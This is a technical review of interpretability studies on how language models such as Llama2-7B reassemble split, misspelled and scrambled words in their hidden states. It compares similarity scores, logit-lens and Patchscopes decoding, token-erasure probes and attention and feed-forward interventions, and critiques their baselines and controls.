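Using the last token does avoid a distortion that arises when studies average the states of all a word's tokens. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that averaging more tokens shrinks what is specific to each token but leaves the common part intact, which raises the similarity to everything. In the example above, with a common part of length 3, averaging four unrelated tokens raises their similarity to another unrelated word from 0.90 to 0.94. Heavily scrambled words often break into more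 tokens, so averaging could make them look better recovered than they are.

### Checking the score against the model's predictions

Wei and colleagues tested whether their score tracks the model's behaviour. They compared the model's predictions for prompts containing the clean word and the scrambled word, using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they diverge. If the score measures recovery, a version of the word with a lower score should lead to a larger divergence. For the same word at scramble ratios i and j, they computed

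C = (score_i − score_j) × (KL_i − KL_j)

with scores from the last layer. C is negative when the version with the lower score has the larger divergence. Wei and colleagues then calculated the share of pairs with a negative C. This share rose sharply for small differences in scramble ratio and approached 1 for the largest difference, which they take as support for the score.

Much of this rise follows from the design. A scramble ratio of 0 means the clean word, so its score is practically 1 and its divergence is 0. Any scrambled version has a lower score and a larger divergence, so a pair that includes the clean word almost always counts as a success. With five scramble ratios, the only pair whose ratios differ by 1 is the clean word and the fully scrambled one.

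The next table shows what the success rate would be if the score did no better than chance at comparing scrambled versions with each other, getting half of those pairs right.

| Difference in scramble ratio | Pairs | Pairs with the clean word | Success rate by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 66.7% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Even a useless score would therefore produce a sharp initial rise that ends at 1. The success rate supports the score only if it is well above these values at the smaller differences. Even then, scrambling a word more could lower the score and change the predictions for separate reasons. A more convincing test would compare different words scrambled to the same degree and check whether those with higher scores also lead to more normal predictions.

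The check also can't reveal a high baseline, because it uses only which score in each pair is higher, not by how much. The success rate could be the same even if every score lay between 0.95 and 1.

### The last layer is mostly about the next word

By the end of the network, a hidden state mainly serves to predict the next token. Tsuji and colleagues summarise a 2024 account by Lad and colleagues that divides the network into four stages. The early layers merge tokens into words, and the next layers add information from the wider context. Later layers turn the result into a prediction of the next token, and the final layers remove noise from that prediction.

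If a prompt ends with the scrambled word, SemRecScore at the last layer and the KL divergence compare the same two vectors in different ways, because the model computes next-token probabilities directly from the last hidden state. The two measures could therefore agree even if neither had much to do with the word's identity. The KL divergence is a more independent check on SemRecScore if the prompt continues after the word.

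Two different words can have similar states at this stage because the same words tend to follow them. After "due to its good", both "relationship" and "cooperation" make "with" a likely next word. A misspelled word and its clean version can also have different states even if the model has recovered the intended word. The clean token "relationship" is a complete word, but after the fragments of "relatinioshp" the next token could be another fragment of the same word, so the model's predictions may differ.

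This could explain some of the late decline in the 70B model even if the model doesn't treat heavily scrambled words as unrelated to the originals. Wei and colleagues didn't test their explanation, and Cao and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, since an older Llama model of the same size could undo most of this kind of scrambling. The altered word's state may also retain some information about the misspelling, which would lower the similarity even if the model had recovered the word. Scores from the middle layers are probably a better guide to whether the model has identified the word.

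### Does context matter?

The scores were almost the same however much of the context was left intact. At a scramble ratio of 0.25, all three models' scores dropped only slightly when no context remained. Even with every inner letter shuffled, the 3B model's scores hardly depended on context. Wei and colleagues repeated the test with different random choices of missing words and got stable results. They also found attention heads that focus on the scrambled word's own fragments with or without context.

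This is good evidence that the letters of a long word are often enough to identify it. "Relatinioshp" has most of its letters in order and resembles only one common English word, so a sentence about Franco and a football club adds little. *Close or Cloze?* (Moffett and Dhingra, 2025) reports a compatible result, that open models' performance at recovering altered words without context correlates with their performance in context. But this correlation could also appear if context helped in every case.

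The experiment is a weaker test of context than it seems, because the hidden state at the scrambled word can't include anything from later words. Replacing those later words with underscores therefore can't affect the score. In Wei and colleagues' example, the phrase "with the dictator at management level" comes after "relatinioshp". Context integrity counts the words in that phrase along with the earlier ones, although only the earlier ones could have helped the model recover the scrambled word.

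Feng and colleagues examined the effect of this restriction by training classifiers to predict properties of a word, such as whether a noun is animate, from the vectors of other words in the sentence. With an ordinary Llama model, the classifiers did badly when they were given the vector of a word that came before the target. They did much better after the model had extra training that let its attention work in both directions.

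Context can also raise a similarity score without helping the model recover the word. When the model is given the full sentence, its states for the clean and scrambled words both contain information about the preceding text, which makes them more alike. Removing that text removes some of this similarity, so the slight drop at zero context doesn't necessarily mean that recovery got worse.

Tsuji and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that models fix typos with the help of the wider context. Their evidence is indirect. They found typo-responsive neurons in the middle layers, where Lad and colleagues locate the use of wider context, but they didn't test what happens without that context. Many words in their dictionary definitions are also much shorter than those in Wei and colleagues' study. A single wrong letter in a short word can leave several plausible readings, so both studies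 may be right about the words they tested.

### When a scrambled word is another word

A model needs context when scrambling turns one word into another. If "from" becomes "form", the tokenizer produces the same token as for a correctly spelled "form", so without earlier text the hidden states are identical too. Wei and colleagues selected words of ten letters or more, which seldom turn into other words when scrambled, so their selection leaves out most of these cases.

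Two words collide if they become identical when their letters are sorted alphabetically. Sperduti counted such collisions in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English that contains 1,094,782 different words when split at spaces. The count covered both a mild version of the sorting, which leaves the first and last letters in place, and an extreme version, which sorts the whole word.

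| | Inner letters sorted | All letters sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Words that collide with another | 1,372 | 13,904 |
| Share of different words | about 0.12% | about 1.27% |
| Average occurrences of each | 1,828 | 2,567 |
| Example | "except" and "expect" | "who" and "how" |

Sperduti's conclusion that collisions are rare depends on counting distinct words rather than occurrences. Most of the million distinct words hardly ever occur, while the colliding ones include "from", "could", "there" and "with". Multiplying the number of colliding words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences for the mild version and 36 million for the extreme one, in which all letters are scrambled. The corpus contains about 100 million words, so about one word in 40 would be ambiguous in the mild version and more than a third in the extreme one.

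Context can usually resolve the ambiguity. To test this, Sperduti hid the colliding word in each sentence that contained one and had BERT, which is trained to fill in blanks, score the candidates. In "I am originally ___ New York", for example, "from" should score higher than "form". BERT scored the right word highest in 96.58% of about 2.6 million sentences for the mild version and 97.01% of about 36 million for the extreme one.

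A word's frequency correlated only very weakly with accuracy. When "cloud" was the right answer, BERT preferred it to the more common "could" 99.9% of the time. Pairs that fit similar sentences were much harder. BERT preferred "spectre" to "sceptre" in only 39.1% of the sentences where "spectre" was correct, and "premiss" to "impress" in 31.3%. Some sentences are ambiguous even to a person, such as "could you give me your number there?", where BERT chose "three" instead of "there".

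These results show how much information the context contains, but not how well a model uses it to read scrambled text. BERT never received the scrambled letters, and the rest of the sentence was clean. BERT could also use the words on both sides of the gap, while a Llama model has only the earlier words when it processes the scrambled one. In "could you give me your number there?", the earlier words are the whole context except the question mark, but in other sentences the clues to the right word come only later.

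A direct test would give a Llama model scrambled words with two possible originals, such as "form" and "from", both with and without the preceding text. It would then compare each scrambled word's hidden state with those of both candidates. If context helps, adding the preceding text should move the state closer to "from" than to "form" when "from" is intended. The similarity to the wrong candidate would also serve as a baseline, because any component shared by all words' hidden states raises both similarities.

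Sperduti's BERT models trained on jumbled Wikipedia text show that a model can handle jumbled words when it has to rely on context. The jumbling sorted the letters of each longer word alphabetically, so "from" and "form" always became the same string. The table gives the models' average scores, out of 1, on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Training text | 500,000 steps | 2 million steps |
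|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.712 | not trained further |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.709 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 |

With longer training, the model with sorted inner letters nearly caught up with the clean one, though the clean model might also have improved with more training. The model with fully sorted words didn't improve, which Sperduti attributes to a real loss of information. Both did worse than the clean model at judging whether sentences are grammatical, a task on which all three scored poorly.

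These models had an easier task than Llama because sorting always changes a word in the same way. "Embedding" becomes "ebddeimng" every time, so a model can learn the sorted form like any other word, without connecting it to the normal spelling. A Llama model may never have encountered "relatinioshp", and has to connect its fragments to the word it learned as "relationship".

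## Decoding studies: at what depth the clean word can be read out

Decoding methods turn a hidden state into a specific word, which is either right or wrong. This largely avoids a problem with similarity scores, which mean little without knowing how similar unrelated words are. Llama2-7B, the model used in most of these studies, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so random guesses would almost never be right. However, different methods find the word at very different depths, even in the same model.

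### Naming the current word with the logit lens

Kaplan and colleagues' version of the logit lens uses the input embeddings instead of the output vectors, which serve to predict the next token. For "youneg", it works like this:

1. Run the model on the text containing "youneg".
2. Take the hidden state h at the word's last token, "neg", after layer ℓ.
3. Compute the dot product of h with the input embedding of every token v in the vocabulary: score(v) = e(v) · h.
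4. Take the token with the highest score as the readout. If it is "young", the layer counts as a success.

The rate of retrieval at a layer is the share of words for which this readout is the clean word.

This is a strict test. If "young" scores 9, "old" 7 and "neg" 4, the readout is "young". But if "youth" scored 9.1, the state would count as a failure, even though it would contain just as much information about the intended word.

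The method also assumes that layers store a word in directions that match its input embedding. Each layer adds to the hidden state, which helps keep vectors comparable across layers. But a layer could store the word in other directions, and the readout would then be wrong even though the word was still there.

### Words, nonwords and typos in Llama2-7B

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether the hidden states differ when fragments form a real word. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four tokens and made nonwords by recombining the fragments, keeping those that usually end words, such as "ing", at the end. They then classified each item as a word or nonword by finding the four training examples whose last-token hidden states were nearest to its own and taking the majority label.

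In the first layers, the classifier did little better than chance. Its accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89% at layer 13 and declined slightly after layer 20. With the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61%, so the distinction depends mainly on the word being complete. The classifier also misclassified "Unitarianism" as gibberish and "nonwith" as a word, which suggests that the model represents rare words less distinctly and that plausible fragments can be mistaken for words.

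This shows that the model detects a word, but not which word it is. To identify the word, Kaplan and colleagues applied the logit lens to words from Wikipedia that have their own token. They split each word at random into two to five tokens and kept the 100 tokens before it in the article as context. In a second version, they added typos to the words. For example, "development" could become "develpoment", which the tokenizer splits into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment".

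| Input | Best single layer | At least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling, artificially split | over 80%, layer 15 | 93.2% |
| Typo | about 40%, near layer 15 | 66% |

The second column is higher because different words become readable at different layers. It is also a more lenient measure, since it counts a word that can be read out at any layer. Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B did better than Llama2-7B on typos, and their rates rose and fell across layers in a similar way. Removing the preceding text lowered the rates only slightly, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that context adds little for most words.

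The difference between the two rows is good evidence that typos make words harder to recover, because the lens works well on correctly spelled words. But correcting the spelling may not account for all of it. Unlike Tsuji and colleagues with their split words, Kaplan and colleagues didn't match the number of fragments, so some typos may have produced more fragments to join. Some typos are also ambiguous, such as "strng", which could be "strong" or "string".

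### Making the model repeat a word from one vector

The logit lens can't read out words such as "unhappiness", which have no token of their own. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that uses the model itself to translate the content of a hidden state into text.

In this method, the researcher first runs the model on the original text and saves one hidden state. The researcher then runs the model on a different prompt containing a placeholder. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the saved one, transformed if necessary, and lets the model continue. The text it generates is the readout.

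Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this method to follow a model as it processed the last token of "Alexander the Great". States from early layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, later ones the Great Depression, and still later ones Alexander. The model first treated "Great" as part of other names and later combined it with the words before it.

Kaplan and colleagues used the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced X with the hidden state of a word's last token. The model had to write out all the word's tokens from that one vector. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama2-7B succeeded for up to 64% of multi-token words. It repeated 77.4% of the words from at least one layer.

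Success also depended on the kind of text. When Kaplan and colleagues looked for words to add to the model's vocabulary, they used a similar test and decoded about 73% of the candidates from English Wikipedia, 58% from biomedical abstracts and 16% from Arabic Wikipedia. They suggest that many Arabic words are missing from what they call the model's inner lexicon.

They then turned the decoded states into new vocabulary entries, using learned linear maps and a short training run for the new entries, and left the rest of the model unchanged. On English Wikipedia, the model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly with the new entries and 52.2% without them. A single vector can therefore replace several fragments with little loss of accuracy, at least for words that the model can repeat.

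However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that in the second run, the layers after the replacement can add information that the saved vector didn't contain. The model might complete the word from a vector that only suggested "unhappi". This would matter even more for typos, which Kaplan and colleagues didn't test in this way. If the model received the state for "youneg" and wrote "young", it might have corrected the spelling only in the second run.

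The logit lens requires a state that already resembles the finished word's embedding, while Patchscopes can succeed with a state that the model can still turn into the word. This may be why Patchscopes works best at layers 5 to 7 and the logit lens at layer 15. The two tests also used different words, so the earlier peak for Patchscopes doesn't show that multi-token words form sooner.

### Why the word becomes harder to read again

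After layer 15, the logit lens finds fewer and fewer of the words. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the hidden state is turning into a prediction of the next token. They found the same decline when they measured cosine similarity to the input embeddings, so differences in vector length don't cause it.

This decline doesn't have to harm the model's understanding. In the middle layers, while "young" is still readable from the state at "neg", attention can copy information from that state to later words. The word's meaning may therefore reach every position where it is needed before the decline.

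It also explains an apparent conflict with the results of Wei and colleagues, where similarity scores kept rising to the last layer in the smaller Llama models. The two states they compared can become more similar even as both move away from the word's input embedding.

### The fragments fade as well

If the model combines fragments into a word, it may no longer need the fragments. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues tested this in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024). They trained probes to predict the tokens at and around a given position from its hidden state, using a separate probe for each layer and each distance, up to three tokens back.

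At the last token of multi-token words and names in Llama-2-7b, the probes could no longer reliably identify the current token or the preceding ones by about the tenth layer. Their accuracy did not drop this way at other tokens. Llama-3-8b showed the same pattern. The researchers had expected the last token to store the tokens before it, so that the state at "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, might contain a trace of "Star".

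Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. The embedding of the last fragment is part of the sum that forms the hidden state, so some layer must either cancel it or add so much else that a linear probe can't detect it. The probe results can't show which happens.

To look for sequences that the model treats as units, they built a score from the change in each probe's confidence:

δ(t, i) = P₁(t, i) − P₉(t, i)

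Here P₁ and P₉ are the probabilities that the probes at layers 1 and 9 give to the correct token, i positions from token t. A large δ means that the token became much harder to read. For a sequence of n tokens ending at position q, the erasure score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

The sum covers the two tokens before each token in the sequence. The sign is plus if the earlier token belongs to the sequence and minus if it doesn't. "Calgary", split into "Cal", "g" and "ary", scores well if "Cal" and "g" become unreadable at "ary". The sequence "g", "ary" scores worse because "Cal" is outside it, so the loss of "Cal" lowers the score.

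The score identifies some convincing units, such as "dramatic" and "silences", but misses most words. In 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences identified for Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, and these included fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, perhaps because its vocabulary is four times as large and its units are often longer phrases.

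A word can therefore lack a high erasure score even if the model has recognised it. Feucht and colleagues tested normal text, so their results don't show whether the fragments of a misspelled word are erased in the same way.

### Recovering words from single characters

Yang and colleagues used a version of the logit lens to study character-level tokenization. They compared the hidden states with the model's output vectors and took the five best matches at every character position. Their recovery score at layer ℓ is

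R(ℓ) = |T ∩ P(ℓ)| / |T|

T is the set of distinct tokens in the text's canonical tokenization. P(ℓ) is the set of tokens that appear among the top five matches at any position in layer ℓ. For "What is natural gas?", T contains "What", "is", "natural", "gas" and "?". If the matches at some layer include all of these except "natural", the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

The study tested three instruction-tuned models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, two from school science exams (ARC) and two on everyday knowledge and elementary science. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost with character-level tokenization, and the highest recovery score at any layer, as a percentage.

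| Questions | Gemma-2-9B: loss | Recovery | Qwen2.5-7B: loss | Recovery | Llama-3.2-3B: loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 3.5 | 96.8 | 2.3 | 75.0 | 35.8 | 72.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4.0 | 96.6 | 4.0 | 75.5 | 33.8 | 73.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.9 | 96.4 | 9.1 | 59.4 | 33.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenbookQA | 7.8 | 95.7 | 8.2 | 61.8 | 30.8 | 60.5 |

All three models recover many tokens, but their recovery scores are a poor guide to how much accuracy they lose. On ARC-Easy, Qwen and Llama have nearly the same peak recovery, yet Llama loses over 15 times as many accuracy points. Gemma recovers almost everything and still loses slightly more accuracy than Qwen. Llama's recovery is 16 points lower on CommonsenseQA than on ARC-Challenge, but it loses almost the same amount of accuracy on both.

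Sorting the tokens by length makes this more puzzling. For tokens of five or more characters, Llama's peak recovery is 0.72 and Qwen's is only 0.39. Long tokens include many of the words that carry a question's meaning, so Qwen should have more trouble than Llama. Llama's peak is also higher for tokens of two, three and four characters, yet Qwen's is slightly higher overall. Yang and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy. It could be partly because the breakdown leaves out single-character tokens, or because the groups may peak at different layers.

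### Early recovery matters more than the peak

The peak score doesn't show at which layer the tokens become readable. In Gemma-2-9B, most become readable in the early layers and stay readable. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B recover only about a quarter in the early layers, and the rest appear suddenly in the middle to late layers. Yang and colleagues found that removing the recovered tokens from the hidden states did much more harm when they started from the early layers onwards than when they started late.

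For Qwen and Llama, the peak therefore mostly counts tokens that become readable too late to affect the answer much. Some of these may be predictions, because the output vectors near the end of the network show what the model is about to write. After reading "n", "a", "t" and "u", the model might rank "natural" highly as something to write, even if it didn't use that token to understand the question.

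Comparing models within a family supports the idea that early recovery matters. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2.5 loses 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. Gemma-2 loses 33.7 points at 2 billion and 3.5 at 9 billion. In both families, the larger models have stronger early recovery. But larger models are also better at most other things, so we can't tell from these few comparisons how much of the improvement comes from early recovery.

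Early recovery also doesn't explain why Qwen does so much better than Llama, since both recover about a quarter of the tokens early. Llama's smaller size doesn't explain the gap either, since Qwen2.5-3B is about the same size as Llama and loses only 6.7 points. Mistral-7B is an even clearer counterexample to the early-recovery explanation. Its recovery is broadly similar to Qwen2.5-7B's, but its accuracy falls from 83.5% to 25.1%, roughly chance with four options.

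Mistral might recover the words and fail at a later step. Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in some models, which can recognise unusually split words but don't respond to them normally. Or the recovery score may overstate what Mistral understands.

The score is generous in several ways. "What is natural gas?" has 20 characters including spaces, so the model gets up to 100 guesses to find five tokens. A match counts wherever it appears, even if "gas" appears at a letter of "What". Common tokens such as "is" are likely to appear among the guesses for other reasons. The question mark is a single character, so the model receives it intact and doesn't have to join characters to recover it. Yang and colleagues give no baseline for how often common words that aren't in the text appear among the matches.

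They checked some of these problems. Counting a token only if it appeared within its own characters lowered the scores slightly, but the pattern across layers stayed the same. Using between one and 20 matches per position instead of five changed the height of the curves more than their shape. The timing is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages. However, even the stricter score can count a prediction made from within the word as recovery.

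### Comparing the depths

Decoding shows the depth at which a word becomes readable, but the information may be present earlier. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find out how early. They split "poor" into "po" and "or", which Llama2-7B reassembles well, and "error" into "err" and "or", which it doesn't. They then copied the hidden state at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run and checked whether the model went on to represent "poor".

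They measured success by how similar the state near the end of the network was to the state for "poor" as a single token. Over thousands of such pairs, copying the state after layer 2 closed at least 80% of the gap between the failed and successful runs. Words split into six tokens didn't reach that level until layer 6. The logit lens doesn't find most split words until about layer 8, so the early layers evidently contain information that it can't detect. Later layers may still have to assemble the word from that information, so the word isn't necessarily complete by layer 2.

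The table compares the studies by relative depth. Where a study gives layer numbers, the percentage is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Some studies count from zero, which shifts the result by one layer.

| Study | Model | Input | Event | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busigin and Pinter | Llama2-7B | only split | copied state leads to the word | 6% (two tokens) to 19% (six) |
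| Busigin and Pinter | 12 models | only split | same, two tokens | 4–31% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Llama2-7B | only split | model repeats the word, best layers | 16–22% |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama2-7B | only split | fragments become unreadable | about 30% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Llama2-7B | only split | words differ most from nonwords | 41% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Llama2-7B | only split | logit lens peak | 47% |
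| Kaplan and colleagues | Llama2-7B | misspelled | logit lens peak | about 47% |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | only split | most tokens readable | early |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B | only split | a quarter readable, then most | early, then middle to late |
| Tsuji and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 | misspelled | many neurons respond to typos | 20–80% in all, also 0–20% in Gemma and 80–100% in the others |
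| Wei and colleagues | Llama 1B and 3B | misspelled (scrambled) | similarity to clean word highest | 100% |

For correctly spelled words in Llama2-7B, the depths range from 6% to 47%. Much of this range arises because studies measure different events. The model first gathers the information that makes up a word, then becomes able to repeat the word from that information, and later reaches the state that most resembles the word's own embedding. A claim that models recover words "in the early layers" or "in the middle layers" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method.

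Only three rows concern misspelled words, and each measures something different. The one direct comparison with split words comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who used the same model and method for both. Typos roughly halved the peak but hardly changed the layer where it occurred. Correcting some typos may still take extra layers. For those words, the hidden state may turn into a prediction of the next token before the clean word becomes readable, which would lower the peak without shifting it.

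The depth also depends on how the model encodes position. Busigin and Pinter found that models with rotary position embedding needed one to three layers to recover two-token words, while models that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten. Model size didn't explain the difference. Results from older models such as GPT-2 may therefore overstate the depth at which most newer models recover a word.

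### When no layer gives the right word

A readout can fail because of the method used. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the standard logit lens doesn't give plausible next-token predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, and that the same feature may take different forms in different layers. But Busigin and Pinter patched hidden states in a BLOOM model and a GPT-Neo model and found that both had enough information to rebuild split words by layer 5. The lens results concern the next token rather than the current word, but they show that a method can fail on models that are working normally.

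The logit lens can be unreliable in early layers, so *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models represent different scripts, used it only on the last ten. The low rates that Kaplan and colleagues found in the first few layers are therefore weak evidence that the word is not yet represented there.

The logit lens found 93.2% of the split words in at least one layer, so it can evidently read most words of this kind. The method is therefore less likely to be at fault for the 34% of words with typos that it never found. Some of those words may still be present in a form that the lens misses, and others were probably ambiguous.

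The model's behaviour can help settle such cases. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama2-7B continued with words such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the hidden state was far from the normal one, which reflected a real failure to recover the word. The model continued with "raft" or "iet", apparently because it took the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

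But an unusual state doesn't always have this effect. Among the fifth of splits whose states were least similar to the clean word's, the model's most likely next token was still the normal one 24% of the time, compared with 78% for the most similar fifth. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a model could represent a word in a different form and still use it normally. Qwen2.5-7B may do this with character-level text, since it answers almost as well as usual even though most of the longer tokens never become readable.

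## Component studies and interventions: which parts of the model recover the word

Decoding shows that a word becomes readable at its last token, but not which components make it readable. In the leading account, attention in the early layers gathers the word's pieces at that token, and feed-forward networks then supply the whole word.

Kaplan and colleagues based this account mainly on Llama2-7B. Researchers have since tested it by copying, deleting or blocking parts of the computation, but nearly always with correctly spelled words split into pieces, so it is much less certain that the same steps correct a misspelling.

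### Attention gathers the pieces

Kaplan and colleagues took 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia articles and measured how strongly the second token attends to the first. For comparison, they measured how strongly single-token words attend to the preceding token. In layers 1 and 2 (counting from zero), attention was significantly higher for the two-token words than for the single-token words. From layer 3 to layer 17 it was lower, and it fell by up to 90% from its early peak. This is the expected pattern if the last token collects information from the other tokens in the early layers and draws little from them afterwards.

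Attention weights are only suggestive, because a head can give a token a lot of weight and still copy nothing useful from it. Busigin and Pinter tested the step directly with their pairs of split words, such as "po" + "or", which Llama2-7B reassembles well, and "err" + "or", which it doesn't. Both end in the same token, so any difference between them at that position must come through attention. Copying only the output of layer 1's attention from the "poor" run into the "error" run closed 53% of the gap between them, measured by similarity to the intact word "poor". No other single component had as large an effect.

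Their controls make this convincing. Copying the same component from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap. For ordinary pairs of whole words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", where there is nothing to reassemble, copying the attention output closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

Three of the layer's heads produced most of the effect, together closing 39% of the gap. The content they picked up from the first token mattered, while copying how they distributed their attention made almost no difference. This content was only weakly aligned with the embedding of the whole word (a cosine similarity of about 0.05), so attention seems to supply information used to form the word rather than the finished word. In longer words, the middle pieces pass information along, each about one layer later than the one before it.

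The heads must somehow give weight to the right tokens. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for the answer in GPT-2's weights, without running the model on any text. GPT-2 adds a position vector p to each token's embedding e. Leaving out some rescaling, the score that decides how much token i attends to token j in the first layer is

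score(i, j) = (eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ + b (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ

where W and b are fixed weights of the head. Multiplying this out gives six terms. The term eᵢ W eⱼᵀ depends only on the two tokens and measures how strongly one attracts the other. For "iens", the token with the highest value in two of the heads is "sap", which makes "sapiens". For "tarian", it is "Liber" in one of them. The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens.

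GPT-2 has therefore learned to link pieces that form real words, and it also tends to link neighbouring pieces in general. Only the second tendency is likely to help with a typo. "You" and "neg" seldom belong to the same word, so the model had little opportunity to learn to link them during training. Newer models encode position differently, so the details may not apply to them.

### Blocking attention within a word

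Yang and colleagues tested the gathering step in another way, by feeding models one character per token and preventing the characters of a word from attending to one another. Before a head turns its scores into weights, they set

A(j, k) = −∞ for all positions j and k within the word

which gives those positions a weight of zero. The characters could still attend to the rest of the text, and later positions could still attend to the individual characters.

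Blocking attention from the early layers onwards greatly lowered accuracy in all three models, while blocking it only from later layers onwards did much less harm. Blocking it in just the first five layers also reduced the number of words the models recovered. Later positions could in principle have assembled the word from its separate letters, but they evidently couldn't make up for the loss.

Blocking so much attention might damage the model in general rather than stop it from recovering words. Yang and colleagues checked this with the question "What is the capital of France?", blocking attention only among the letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 99.98% to 18%, with "Rome" at 17% and "Berlin" at 12%. The model still processed the text as a question about a capital city but could no longer identify the country. This is a single example, and they don't report a more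 systematic control, such as blocking an equal number of connections between different words. Still, the result agrees with Busigin and Pinter's, which came from a quite different method.

### Feed-forward networks supply the word

To look for the second step, Kaplan and colleagues applied the logit lens to each feed-forward network's output, rather than to the whole hidden state, using the misspelled words from their earlier experiment. The output of at least one feed-forward network matched the clean word for 70% of these words, compared with 66% for the hidden state. The match also tended to appear a few layers earlier, as expected if the feed-forward networks are its source. Their introduction gives a figure of 85% of the evaluated words, but the experiment they describe used typos, so 70% is the safer figure for misspellings.

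They then deleted these outputs, though only for correctly spelled words. They split words at common endings, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and identified the feed-forward outputs that the lens decoded as the whole word. These occurred in about 5% of layers, or one or two of Llama2-7B's 32. Setting them to zero reduced the share of words that the lens could decode from the hidden state, from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen feed-forward outputs had little effect.

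Some of this drop follows from the method, because they deleted exactly the vectors that the lens reads as the word and then used the lens to check whether the word was still there. A second test avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. They asked for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two:

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name intact | 95% |
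| Country name split | 88% |
| Split, random feed-forward outputs deleted | 74% |
| Split, outputs matching the country deleted | 41% |

The deletion caused a drop of 47 percentage points, 33 more than random deletion. This is good evidence that the model needs these outputs to recover the meaning of a split name. A stricter control would delete outputs that don't match the country from the same layers, since those layers may also help the model look up facts.

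Busigin and Pinter isolated the same step with word pairs that share their first token, such as "fo" + "lder", which the model reassembles well, and "fo" + "od", which it doesn't. Attention brings nearly the same information to the last token in both words. Copying layer 1's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of its feed-forward network closed 53%. After this second copy, the model's most likely next token matched the intact word's in 27% of cases, compared with 2% before copying and 3% when the copied output came from an unrelated word. They found the same order, attention and then feed-forward networks, in all 12 models they tested.

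The two studies place the second step at different depths. Kaplan and colleagues see the feed-forward networks' contribution emerge from about layer 3 or 4, while Busigin and Pinter find that the crucial feed-forward networks are in the first few layers. After layer 3, deleting any one feed-forward output hardly lowered the final similarity to the intact word. The studies' different measures may explain this, since an early output can contain the information needed to rebuild a word without yet resembling the word's embedding. Kaplan and colleagues also chose the layers separately for each word, and averaging across words would nearly erase the effect of a layer that matters for only a few of them.

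### A stored word or a computed one?

Kaplan and colleagues describe the second step as retrieval from an inner lexicon stored in the feed-forward networks. Busigin and Pinter dispute this. They multiplied the output of layer 1's feed-forward network by factors between 0 and 4. Similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at a factor of 1 (normal strength), then declined. They argue that looking up a stored entry would have produced a sudden jump, so the network must compute the word continuously from its pieces.

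But this test can't show whether the network retrieves a stored vector. Even if it did retrieve a single vector v, the experiment would add αv to the hidden state, so the state would still change smoothly with α. Varying the network's input would be more informative. If the output suddenly switched to "poor" as the information from "po" gradually increased, that would suggest retrieval. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon, in which the model combines several vectors to form a word.

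The question matters for typos because a strict lookup table would need an entry for each misspelling, or at least a way to match unfamiliar combinations of pieces to existing entries. A continuous computation could give a result near "young" for many combinations that resemble it. Neither study tested this.

### Heads that attend to scrambled words

Wei and colleagues did study attention to altered words. They added up the attention that the last token of a scrambled word pays to all the word's tokens, including itself:

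AttentionSelf = Σₕ Σₜ Aₕ(last, t)

where h runs over the attention heads in a layer and t over the word's tokens. This sum was higher for more heavily scrambled words in every layer of all three Llama models. Removing the rest of the sentence left the pattern across layers much the same.

They also identified what they call form-sensitive heads. In the 1B model, heads 2 and 3 of the lowest layer attended to the word's tokens whenever the word was scrambled, but not when it was clean. Heads 12 and 26 did so in some of the middle layers, and heads 14, 24 and 25 in the last. More heads did this as scrambling increased, but the same ones remained prominent.

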